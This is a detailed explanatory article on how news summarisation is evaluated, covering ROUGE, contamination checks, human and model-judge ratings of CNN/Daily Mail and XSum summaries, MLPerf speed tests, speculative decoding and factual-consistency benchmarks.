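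HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists the settings for repeating each of its published comparisons. The original set of tasks, now called Classic, uses at most 1,000 test items per task. Before version 0.2.4, HELM ran each task three times, with a new draw of worked examples each time. It now runs each task once, which takes a third of the compute but makes the score depend more on which examples it draws.

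The other common tool is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. A version of it on GitHub includes a CNN/Daily Mail task that uses version 3.0.0 of the dataset, which keeps real names. Its zero-shot prompt is "Summarize the following article:", followed by the article and then "Summary:". The harness reports ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

This prompt doesn't give a length, so a chat model may answer with several paragraphs, which will lower its ROUGE scores. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, a task can set a temperature, a maximum number of tokens and strings at which the model must stop. A token limit doesn't make the model plan a shorter summary, though, and cuts the text off, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

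The same settings include filters for cleaning the output. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before their answer, which has to be removed because ROUGE would count every word of it. The harness has had an option to do this since July 2025, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the page for the version released in May 2026. The marker that ends the reasoning differs between models, so the tester has to supply it. If a reasoning model scores far below its predecessor, the tester may have forgotten to use this option.

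### Models that have trained on the datasets

Even a careful protocol can give a misleading score if the model was trained on the same data, for example during instruction tuning. T0, which Goyal and colleagues compared with GPT-3, and FLAN, a similar model from Google, were both instruction-tuned on mixtures of tasks that included CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Both models were therefore trained on many of the references and partly learned their style, as a fine-tuned summariser does.

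Goyal and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores that show how much T0 benefits from having trained on the two datasets. They also tested both models on Newsroom, a collection from 38 publications that was not in T0's training mixture.

| ROUGE-L | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum | Newsroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | 28.46 | 33.95 | 35.84 | 21.41 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 24.71 | 28.08 | 20.60 | 22.18 |
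| T0's lead | +3.75 | +5.87 | +15.24 | −0.77 |

T0 beats GPT-3 on every dataset it trained on and does slightly worse on the one it didn't train on. Its lead is largest on XSum, where the references follow one publisher's style and often contain facts that a model can only guess from having read similar stories. Summary length explains little of that lead. On BBC articles, GPT-3's sentences averaged 27.7 words and T0's 20.0, but even a 27.7-word summary could in principle score above 90 against an average XSum reference.

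T0's advantage could come entirely from the training split, which is a legitimate way to learn a task. Contamination occurs when the test items themselves are in the training data. Removing the datasets from a model's training mixture isn't enough to prevent it, because every article is also a public web page. A model trained on the BBC's page for the ferry story would have seen the reference summary directly above the rest of the article.

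*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes a test for whether a model has seen a benchmark's data in training. The tester names the dataset and split, gives the model the first part of an item and asks for the rest, then repeats the request without naming the dataset. If a model given "All 62 people on board" and the name of XSum's test split finishes the original sentence about the ferry word for word, it has probably memorised it. A whole split counts as contaminated if naming the dataset reliably brings the completions closer to the originals, or if several completions match almost exactly. By this test, GPT-4 had been exposed to XSum.

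A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because a model may have learned from a page without being able to recite it, and developers may train models not to reproduce news text. The test also doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the model's ROUGE score. Goyal and colleagues noticed no difference in quality between GPT-3's summaries of old test articles and new ones, but this was an impression from reading them, not a measurement. lm-evaluation-harness has a setting for removing contaminated test items, but it is off by default.

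### Fresh articles from the same outlets

The simplest way to avoid testing a model on articles it saw in training is to use articles published after its training data ends. Goyal and colleagues did this for their main comparison because OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-3 was trained on. All their CNN and BBC articles were published between March and June 2022.

They left out the Daily Mail, citing a rating site that scores its factual reporting as low. The choice is reasonable for a reading test, but it changes what the test covers, because nine tenths of the CNN/Daily Mail test articles come from the Daily Mail. A model's score on the new CNN articles is therefore more comparable to its score on the old CNN articles alone than to its score on the usual combined set.

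Goyal and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of fresh articles, so they didn't need references. ROUGE scoring requires collecting new highlights or opening sentences as well, and these will have the same faults as the old ones.

A fresh set also goes out of date. Articles from 2022 were published before the training cutoff of any current chat model, so they no longer protect against contamination. Each new generation of models needs a new set, and the tester has to run the older models on it too, because scores on different articles aren't comparable. This gets harder when a company withdraws an old model. Open models are easier to retest because anyone can keep their weights.

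## How people and model judges rate the summaries

Instead of using ROUGE, testers can ask people to compare each summary with the article, which removes the need for a reference summary. They can also include the journalist's reference among the systems' summaries to see how raters score it.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a model to predict which one people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for a summarising model. Human raters judged its summaries better than those of a model trained with ROUGE as the reward. Without any fine-tuning on news, the model also wrote summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles that raters scored nearly as high as the references. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference. The first three sentences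 were longer and so covered more, but the references also left out main points that a visitor to the page would have seen in the headline.

### Preferences that contradict ROUGE

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues had people compare BRIO, T0 and the instruction-tuned GPT-3 on their 100 new CNN articles and 100 new BBC ones. For each article, three people saw the three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. Goyal and colleagues did not define a good summary but asked the raters to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. Sixty people in the US rated the CNN summaries, and 60 in the UK rated the BBC ones.

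The table shows how often most of an article's raters picked each system.

| Share of articles | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

Raters clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries on both the CNN and BBC articles. Those who ranked BRIO last on the BBC articles often mentioned misleading or incorrect information, as expected from a model trained on XSum's references. On the CNN articles, raters complained that T0's summaries were short and used long quotations while missing the main points.

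Raters disagreed much more than these percentages suggest. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 as best on fewer than 30% of the articles. On more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one of the three picked BRIO as best, and the same was true of T0 on the BBC articles.

People preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's, but ROUGE ranked the two systems the other way round. On 500 articles from the standard XSum test set, BRIO scored 41.04 on ROUGE-L and GPT-3 scored 20.60. This gap is wider than the 5 to 10 points at which Deutsch and colleagues had found that ROUGE ranked systems correctly, but they tested it on systems from before the chat models.

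Some of that gap comes from the articles. The XSum test set omits their opening sentences, which favours BRIO, but people saw the complete articles, which favours GPT-3. The CNN results don't have this problem. BRIO scores 6.7 points higher there on ROUGE-L (31.44 to 24.71), but people preferred GPT-3 by 58% to 36%. GPT-3's CNN summaries were about ten words longer than BRIO's, which may explain some of that preference.

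Goyal and colleagues also tried automatic scores that use only the article, but these were no better at reproducing the human ranking on both datasets. DAE, the grammar-based checker that Guo and colleagues later used to clean training data, scored GPT-3 at 0.667 and BRIO at 0.758 on the CNN articles, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error in GPT-3's summaries. One reason for GPT-3's low score is that DAE and some similar checkers learned what a correct summary looks like from the reference summaries. Scores tended to fall as rewording rose. DAE ranked GPT-3 below BRIO on CNN, where GPT-3 reworded more, and above BRIO on XSum's BBC articles, where it reworded less.

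### Rating the references themselves

An overall preference doesn't show what raters liked. Zhang and colleagues evaluated summaries from ten models, along with the reference summaries, for 100 validation articles from each dataset. For each summary, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, marked whether it was faithful and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

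| | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, zero-shot | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| The same model, five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Base GPT-3, zero-shot | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 | 80% | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| The same model, five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 | 69% | 4.69 | 4.03 |
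| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and prompt on XSum, counting the two fine-tuned summarisers, and raters found 16 of them more faithful than the references. The exception was the smallest base model, which had 350 million parameters and was given no examples. The references probably scored low largely because the articles were missing their opening sentences, which Zhang and colleagues restored only for a later experiment.

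Giving the instruction-tuned model five examples from XSum made its summaries less faithful, but raised their coherence from 4.41 to 4.83 and left their relevance about the same. The model seems to have learned both the smooth single sentence and the unsupported details typical of XSum's summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe the summaries as worse, which is fair if faithfulness matters most, but a rater who gave only an overall score might have disagreed.

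### Why ROUGE-L follows faithfulness on one dataset and not the other

Zhang and colleagues then checked how closely the ranking of systems by automatic scores matched the ranking by these ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which is negative if two rankings disagree on more pairs of systems than they agree on.

| Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and human ratings | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
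| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| XSum | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. Four other metrics that compare a summary with its reference showed the same pattern. Their rank correlations (tau) with faithfulness were 0.54 to 0.58 on CNN/Daily Mail but −0.08 to −0.23 on XSum. One of the four was BERTScore, so matching by meaning doesn't fix this.

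Three systems show how tau can be negative. On Goyal and colleagues' XSum articles, BRIO scored 41.04 on ROUGE-L, Pegasus 39.63 and the instruction-tuned GPT-3 20.60. Zhang and colleagues' raters found 58% of BRIO's XSum summaries faithful, 57% of Pegasus's and 97% of GPT-3's. BRIO ranks above Pegasus on both measures, but GPT-3 ranks last on ROUGE-L and first on faithfulness. One pair is therefore in the same order and two are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. BRIO and Pegasus score well on ROUGE-L because they imitate the XSum references, which includes adding unsupported details.

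The effect of worked examples in the prompts points to the same cause. On both datasets, the examples make a model's summaries more like the references. On CNN/Daily Mail they also made the base models far more faithful, because without examples these models often ignored the request. The middle-sized model's faithfulness rose from 29% to 97%. On XSum, faithfulness fell for all five models that the raters scored with and without examples. Summaries that resemble the references therefore tend to be more faithful on CNN/Daily Mail and less faithful on XSum. ROUGE-L does well on XSum coherence because the XSum references are coherent.

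Most of the 0.54 on CNN/Daily Mail probably comes from separating the base models that ignored the request from all the other systems. Among the three systems above, ROUGE-L on the Daily Mail articles again puts BRIO first and GPT-3 last, while the faithfulness ratings run in the opposite order (94%, 97% and 99%), though those differences are small. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L wrongly scored fine-tuned summarisers above the other language models as a group, but among the prompted models alone, a ROUGE-L gap of more than 5 points usually did mean better human ratings.

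Zhang and colleagues tested whether better references would help, using summaries by their freelance writers. They had chosen the writers after a trial round and asked them to write as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news. When they recalculated ROUGE-L on XSum against these summaries, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it covers one score on one dataset.

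The writers earned $4 per summary, which took them 12 to 15 minutes, and three of them summarised each article. At that rate, replacing the references for all 11,334 XSum test articles would cost about $136,000.

### Paid writers against GPT-3

The freelance summaries were also a fairer human comparison for GPT-3 than the reference summaries. Raters on Mechanical Turk judged 93% of a sample of them faithful and scored them 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. Averaged over the two datasets, GPT-3 scored 98% for faithfulness, 4.26 for coherence and 4.40 for relevance. The freelancers and GPT-3 therefore scored similarly, and both scored well above the references.

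Zhang and colleagues then recruited six people, including one of the writers, and showed each of them the same 100 pairs of summaries without saying which summary in each pair was GPT-3's. The two sets had nearly the same average length. For each pair, the raters chose the better summary and the one with more facts.

Overall, the raters liked the two equally. Zhang and colleagues had expected the writers to include more facts because they reworded more, but raters found the more abstractive summary more informative only 51.1% of the time.

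The raters agreed with each other very little. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.32 for the number of facts and 0.07 for overall preference. An even split with so little agreement can mean that the summaries are equally good, or that different people prefer different summaries. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because individual raters had consistent preferences.

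One example is a rater who had also worked as a writer. This rater's own summaries reworded the articles a good deal, yet the rater preferred GPT-3's more extractive summaries 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so this rater may have had no real preference.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field may have reached the limit of what tests on single news articles can show. They suggested testing summaries in specific applications, where raters would have clearer grounds for preferring one summary over another.

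### "Almost dead" and "not dead yet"

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) went further in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They argued that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary, since about 70% of the 100 recent papers they sampled mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. They based their argument on human comparisons of summaries across five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue and computer code, and writing summaries in another language. To avoid contamination, they collected 50 new items per task from the same kinds of source as the older datasets, such as the Daily Mail's website.

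Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one overall. Each single news article had six summaries: the human reference and those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, BART and T5. This made 15 pairs per article and 750 per student. The three GPT models beat both the references and the fine-tuned summarisers on every task. The students' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.558 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

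Pu and colleagues also had annotators count the sentences containing unsupported content. They found 62 such sentences in the human summaries of groups of articles and 5 in GPT-4's. For single news articles, the kind that CNN/Daily Mail contains, the counts were 13 and 8, a difference that could be due to chance. About 8 of the 13 human sentences contained information from outside the article, as did 4 of GPT-4's 8.

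The human-written references were the weak point of the news comparison. Pu and colleagues built their dataset the way CNN/Daily Mail was built, so the references had the faults of website highlights. They described some of them as lacking fluency or leaving out information. Beating such references was not a new result by 2023. Zhang and colleagues' models had done so in 2022, and summaries copied from an article's opening sentences had done so in 2020.

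In June 2026, Liu and colleagues replied with *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Crowd workers ranked six summaries of each source, one by a person and one by each of the five 2026 models. They also scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The human summary beat each model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset.

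This result does not apply directly to CNN/Daily Mail or XSum, because Liu and colleagues used neither. Of their five datasets, only the groups of news articles about the same event resemble the two benchmarks, and each summary there covers several articles instead of one. CNNSum, despite its name, is a set of Chinese novels.

The two studies reach opposite results. The 2026 models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, so the difference must come from how people tested the models.

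The 2026 study differs partly in its references. They include synopses of novels by human editors and the EU's official summaries of its laws, which were written to stand alone. To check that the models hadn't seen these references in training, Liu and colleagues also paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries without AI, with up to two hours for each. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For the groups of news articles, the lead over the models' average rose from 0.38 to 0.44 points on informativeness and from 0.32 to 0.38 on faithfulness.

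Liu and colleagues put more weight on another difference, the separate rating of each quality. They think people who give only an overall preference can mistake a smooth summary for an informative one. They tested this and the effect of the prompt on 120 sources. The table shows how often the human summary beat the models' summaries on each quality.

| Request to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
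| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed instructions | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One sentence asking for a summary | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| List the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Under every prompt, the models match or beat people on coherence but lose on content. This doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The figures of 66% to 90% come from the overall ranking, not the separate ratings, so the 2026 raters preferred the human summaries even when they gave a single verdict. Rating four qualities first may have made them think harder about content before they ranked, but Liu and colleagues did not run a version without the separate ratings.

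The studies also used different raters. Liu and colleagues had experts with doctorates rate 20 samples per dataset, gave the same samples to 787 applicants, and admitted only the 167 whose ratings closely matched the experts' on every quality. They later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted from the other raters'. Agreement (alpha) on the separate qualities was between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.07 for overall preference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Some of the increase comes from clearer questions, and some from excluding people who disagreed. The resulting ratings consistently measure what experts value in a summary, while Goyal and colleagues, who recruited ordinary web readers and gave them no definition of a good summary, measured something closer to popular taste.

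Source length probably matters most for the two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into thirds by length and compared the ratings that models gave the summaries. Human-written summaries led model-written ones on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, model-written summaries led slightly for the shortest third, but human-written ones led for the longest. The articles in both benchmarks are much shorter than research papers, so a person has less to gain from choosing details carefully.

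None of these studies had people rate 2026 models on CNN/Daily Mail or XSum. Those models would almost certainly beat the original reference summaries, as GPT-3 did in 2022. It is unclear whether they would beat paid writers on short news articles, since GPT-3 already matched those writers.

### How a model judge works

Human ratings take time and money, and developers who change a model every week can't wait for them. Many therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores a summary using the article and a description of what makes a summary good. A model judge doesn't need a reference summary, which is useful for datasets like XSum, whose references often contain details that aren't in the article.

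The best-known early version is *G-Eval* (Yang Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4. The tester describes the task and the quality to be judged, such as coherence, and GPT-4 drafts evaluation steps, such as reading the article, finding its main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a clear order. GPT-4 then receives these steps with an article and a summary, and fills in a form with a score.

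A judge that scores summaries in whole numbers from 1 to 5 can't rank them if it gives most of them a 4. *G-Eval* therefore multiplies each possible score by the probability that the model gives it and adds the results, as Notes by Lex's *G-EVAL* explains. Suppose the judge gives one summary of the ferry story a 10% chance of 3, a 60% chance of 4 and a 30% chance of 5. Its score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5, or 4.2. Another summary with chances of 40%, 50% and 10% for the same scores gets 3.7. The most likely answer is 4 for both, but the weighted scores rank the first summary higher.

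On summarisation, these scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, well above earlier automatic measures. This figure can't be compared directly with the Kendall's taus for ROUGE, because the two statistics have different scales. The correlation is still only moderate, and a judge at that level would often prefer the worse of two similar summaries.

Current judges agree with people more closely, at least in the one recent test that reports agreement in detail. Liu and colleagues also used their five 2026 models as judges. Each judge saw the source and all six summaries, labelled A to F, in one prompt. It rated the summaries on the same four criteria as the crowd workers had, and also ranked them overall. For each of the 15 pairs of summaries, Liu and colleagues checked whether the judge preferred the same one as most of the people.

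| Quality | Agreement with people on pairs, across the five judges | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informativeness | 78.8–84.2% | 0.72–0.78 |
| Faithfulness | 73.4–82.5% | 0.66–0.74 |
| Coherence | 71.5–78.3% | 0.70–0.78 |
| Conciseness | 72.2–77.6% | 0.61–0.76 |

Random guessing would agree with people on 50% of pairs, but pairs that include the human summary are easier than the rest because people so often preferred it. A judge that always ranked the human summary first and ordered the models at random would agree on roughly 60% of pairs. The model judges did better than that but still disagreed with the crowd on about one pair in five, and a developer comparing two versions of the same model has harder pairs to judge.

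The model judges as a group preferred the human summaries even more strongly than people did, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues think the judges applied the criteria more evenly, but the counting method may be enough to explain the difference. They averaged the judges' rankings before deciding which summary had won, whereas they counted each person's ranking separately. Averaging first makes any real preference look stronger. For example, if three raters each independently prefer the human summary 75% of the time, a majority of them prefers it 84% of the time.

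### Position, length and fluency

Model judges can respond to features of a summary, or of the prompt, that have little to do with its quality.

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a summary because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picks the first of two equally good summaries 60% of the time, a new model whose summary always comes first will win 60% of its comparisons without being any better. Liu and colleagues shuffled the six summaries separately for each source and each judge. Judges can still favour a position, but shuffling spreads the benefit evenly over the systems. Another method is to show each pair in both orders and count only the verdicts that stay the same.

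Length is harder to deal with, because a longer summary often contains more. The ferry summary with two extra sentences gives the cause of the accident and the cancelled sailings, so a judge that prefers it may be right. Preferring the longer summary is a bias when the extra words add nothing or the reader wanted one sentence. People also tend to favour longer summaries, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths of the two sets before comparing them. A preference for length can't explain why the human summaries came out ahead in the 2026 study, since they were shorter relative to their sources.

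Fluency similarly affects how judges rate content. According to earlier research reviewed by Liu and colleagues, model judges tend to reward fluent, generic text. This may help current models, whose summaries they found to have simpler sentences and more repeated vocabulary than people's. Scoring each quality separately limits this bias, because a fluent summary with little content can then gain points only for fluency. In their results, human summaries had little or no advantage on coherence and conciseness, but all the judges favoured them on informativeness and faithfulness.

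Model judges may also favour text like their own. *G-Eval* raised this concern in 2023, and Liu and colleagues left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries. However, models from different companies may share preferences because their training was similar, and leaving out a model's verdicts on itself can't remove these shared preferences.

### XSum articles without XSum references

A July 2025 study by Deng and colleagues is typical of how people now use XSum. They considered a news service that shows its readers summaries by a small model running locally. The developer needs to know how bad the worst summaries are, since a few confusing or false ones can lose readers' trust even if the average is good. Deng and colleagues had Qwen2 7B summarise XSum articles, and two model judges scored each summary from 0 to 1 for coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. The researchers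 did not use the BBC's opening sentences as references. For each quality, they wanted to know the average score among the worst 20% of summaries.

The two judges were Llama 3.1 models, a large one with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. The large judge is more reliable but costs more to run, so Deng and colleagues assumed that the developer had only 100 of its scores, along with 10,000 from the small judge. Their method, QuEst, starts from the small judge's estimate and corrects it by how far the two judges differ on the 100 summaries both scored.

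For example, suppose the small judge's worst-fifth average is 0.70 over the 10,000 summaries and 0.68 over the 100, and the large judge's is 0.60 over the same 100. The small judge's average is 0.08 too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08, or 0.62. The method also sets a weight for the small judge's scores, based on how closely they follow the large judge's. If the weight is zero, the method ignores the small judge.

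Compared with using the 100 large-judge scores alone, this reduced the squared error of the estimates by 7%, averaged over 50 trials. It also reduced the volume of the range of plausible values for the three qualities together, by 34% if the developer calculates a separate interval for each and by 7% if the calculation allows for the links between them. The 34% overstates the benefit because separate intervals produce a much larger region to begin with. Allowing for the links shrinks that region to about a third of its size even without the small judge.

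Rating summaries without references avoids most of XSum's known faults. The summary doesn't have to match one journalist's wording, and the article's missing opening sentence matters much less as long as the judges and the summariser receive the same text.

Deng and colleagues treated the large Llama's scores as the truth and did not compare them with human ratings of these summaries, so their error figures measure how far estimates are from that model's scores. If the large judge overrates fluent summaries, the correction moves the small judge's estimate towards the same error. The method would work equally well with 100 human ratings in place of the large judge's scores, and Deng and colleagues use human answers this way in a separate experiment on opinion polls.

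## Tests of speed, fact-checking and self-recognition that use these articles

Deng and colleagues used XSum articles to estimate how bad a model's worst summaries were. Other tests don't mainly measure summary quality. Hardware makers use CNN/Daily Mail to time their machines, researchers use old summaries from both datasets to test fact-checking programs, and other researchers test whether a model can tell its own summaries from ones it didn't write.

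### Timing hardware with CNN/Daily Mail

MLCommons, an industry group, runs a series of speed tests called MLPerf Inference. It sets the model, dataset and minimum accuracy for each test, and companies submit the speeds they reach on their own machines. One test has the model summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles, and it originally used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In round 5.1, from September 2025, MLCommons replaced GPT-J with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the dataset. Round 6.1 followed in September 2026 and may have changed or dropped this test, so the details below apply to round 5.1.

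The articles suit a speed test because they are long and their summaries are short, averaging 778 and 73 tokens by MLCommons' count. A model processes an article's tokens in parallel but produces the summary one token at a time. These phases use the hardware differently, so MLCommons sets a separate time limit for each. In the server test, the first token must appear within 2 seconds and each later one within 100 milliseconds, which allows about 9 seconds for a 73-token summary. A stricter interactive version reduces these limits to 0.5 seconds and 30 milliseconds, allowing under 3 seconds for the same summary. An older datacenter edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists a single 20-second limit for GPT-J.

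Actual hardware is much faster when it handles many articles at once. NVIDIA's *Data Center / Cloud* page lists a record of 18,370 tokens per second per GPU for the Llama test, or about 250 summaries of 73 tokens every second.

MLCommons says it also chose Llama for its large context window, which holds 128,000 tokens against GPT-J's 2,048. The test uses little of that window, since the average article would fit into GPT-J's twice. The edge edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, which covers smaller machines, still lists a maximum of 2,048 tokens for the Llama test.

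### ROUGE as a check that the model is still the same

Much of the speed comes from software. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reports that the same Intel system with four graphics cards ran up to 36% faster in round 6.1 than in round 6.0. One common way to speed up a model is to store its parameters with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. This saves memory and time, but the rounding can make the model worse. MLPerf therefore needs a way to reject submissions that gain speed by making the model worse.

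In MLPerf's Closed division, where everyone has to use the same model, a submission must keep at least 99% of the original model's ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores on the 13,368 validation articles. Edge submissions use a random 5,000 of them. MLCommons' post announcing the Llama test gives only the 99% target, measured against a 16-bit version of the model, but its edge results page gives 99% and 99.9% targets, both measured against a 32-bit version. The results page also lists the same original scores for Llama as for GPT-J, to four decimal places, so somebody probably copied the GPT-J row. The table therefore uses GPT-J.

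| | Original GPT-J | Minimum at 99% | Minimum at 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 42.99 | 42.56 | 42.94 |
| ROUGE-2 | 20.12 | 19.92 | 20.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.99 | 29.69 | 29.96 |

ROUGE is easier to defend for comparing a model with its compressed copy than as a measure of quality. Its main faults appear when it is used to compare systems that write differently, because it penalises rewording the journalist's summary, writing at a different length or choosing different facts. A model and its compressed copy write in the same way, so these penalties affect both scores about equally. The poor quality of the references also matters little, as long as both models are scored against the same ones. Because the test averages over thousands of articles, a fall of 1% is unlikely to be noise.

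However, a compressed model can make a fair number of new errors and still meet a target for average ROUGE. Suppose the summaries and references have 53 words each, and the compressed model gets a name wrong that the original got right, in the middle of a phrase that matches the reference. This loses two matching bigrams and lowers that summary's ROUGE-2 by about 3.8 points. The 99% target allows an average fall of 0.2 points, so the model could make this mistake in about one summary in 19 and still pass. At 99.9% it would be about one in 190. Chance gains in some summaries can also offset losses in others.

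A model could also look faster by stopping early. One of the edge tests measures the time to finish a whole summary, and a shorter summary doesn't necessarily lower ROUGE, because cutting words that don't match the reference raises precision. The results page therefore also requires the total length of the summaries to be more than 90% of the original's.

I think a more direct check would compare the compressed model's summaries with the original model's instead of with the journalists' highlights. ROUGE would suit this well because the two models' summaries should be nearly identical, so any difference in wording is evidence of a change.

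### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding is the best-known way to speed up a model without changing its output. A large model normally has to run in full once for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say five, and the large model checks them all in a single run, because it can check them in parallel. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own choice and replaces that token with its own. The small model then drafts again from there.

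At a temperature of 0, the large model rejects a drafted token if it would have picked a different one, so the final text is the same as it would have written alone. At higher temperatures, it accepts a drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under each model, so that the final text has the same distribution as the large model's own.

The gain in speed depends on how often the large model accepts a draft. If it accepts each token with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model drafts k tokens, then one run of the large model yields on average (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a) tokens. With five drafted tokens, the average is 2.0 if a is 50% and 3.7 if a is 80%. The real gain is usually smaller because drafting also takes time.

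Copied text is easier for the small model to draft because the words are already in the article. The invented sentence from earlier was "The council will close the town's Victorian library in March because repairs to the roof would cost £2m." If a summary begins "The council will close the town's", even a weak model can predict "Victorian library". If it begins "A historic library will", the large model might continue with "shut", "close" or "have to", and the small model is less likely to pick the same continuation.

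Apoorv Saxena's *Prompt Lookup Decoding* (2023) produces drafts without a small model. The program searches the prompt for the last few words written and uses the words that follow them as the draft. In Saxena's test with Mistral 7B, this made summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles about 2.4 times as fast on average. It should help much less with summaries in the style of XSum's references, in which nearly all the three-word sequences are absent from the article.

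Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published speculative decoding with a small model in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and tested it on CNN/Daily Mail. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind also published the method, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), and tested it on XSum. The table gives the speed-up over running the large model alone.

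| Task | Large and small model | Most likely token | Random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail | T5, 11 billion and 77 million parameters | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| English–German translation | The same | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| XSum | Chinchilla, 70 billion, and a 4-billion model | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Writing computer code | The same | – | 2.5 |

The higher figures for CNN/Daily Mail are only weak evidence that copying helps, because the two groups used different models. The DeepMind group's small model was also relatively slow, taking about 13% as long per token as the large one. The translation results suggest that predictable text helps, whether or not it is copied. A German translation copies almost nothing from the English, yet Leviathan and colleagues' large model accepted 75% of the drafted tokens there and 65% on CNN/Daily Mail (choosing the most likely token each time). A clean comparison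 would run one pair of models on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum with the same settings.

The DeepMind group also used ROUGE as MLPerf does. Its large model by itself scored 15.7 on ROUGE-2, and with speculative decoding it scored 15.6, a difference that rounding alone could explain.

MLPerf has started to allow speculative decoding, in two interactive tests in round 6.1, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). This makes the choice of dataset matter more, because speeds measured on predictable text will be higher than those users get with less predictable text.

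### Testing whether a program can spot an unsupported summary

Summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful can also test fact-checking programs. The program gets the article and the summary and has to give the same verdict as the people did.

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first sets of summaries labelled for factual errors, now usually called CoGenSumm. Crowd workers checked summaries by systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail and found errors in about a quarter of those by the newer systems. Falke and colleagues hoped to use an entailment model to pick a correct summary from several candidates, but the models of the time weren't good enough. XSumFaith consists of 2,500 summaries of 500 XSum articles, labelled by Maynez and colleagues' annotators.

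*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) puts these two sets and four others into one format, with a yes-or-no label for every summary. The test split has 400 summaries from CoGenSumm and 1,250 from XSumFaith, which is half of Maynez and colleagues' data.

Only about 10% of the XSumFaith summaries in this split count as supported, so a program that labelled every summary unsupported would be right about 90% of the time. *SummaC* therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported summaries and the accuracy on unsupported ones. On this measure, the same program would score 50%.

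Laban and colleagues also proposed their own method. Entailment models are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences and do badly with whole articles, so the method scores every article sentence against every summary sentence. The simplest version takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. A trained version had a balanced accuracy of 66.4% on XSumFaith and 81.7% on SummEval's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. It reached only 64.7% on CoGenSumm, so low scores aren't limited to XSum.

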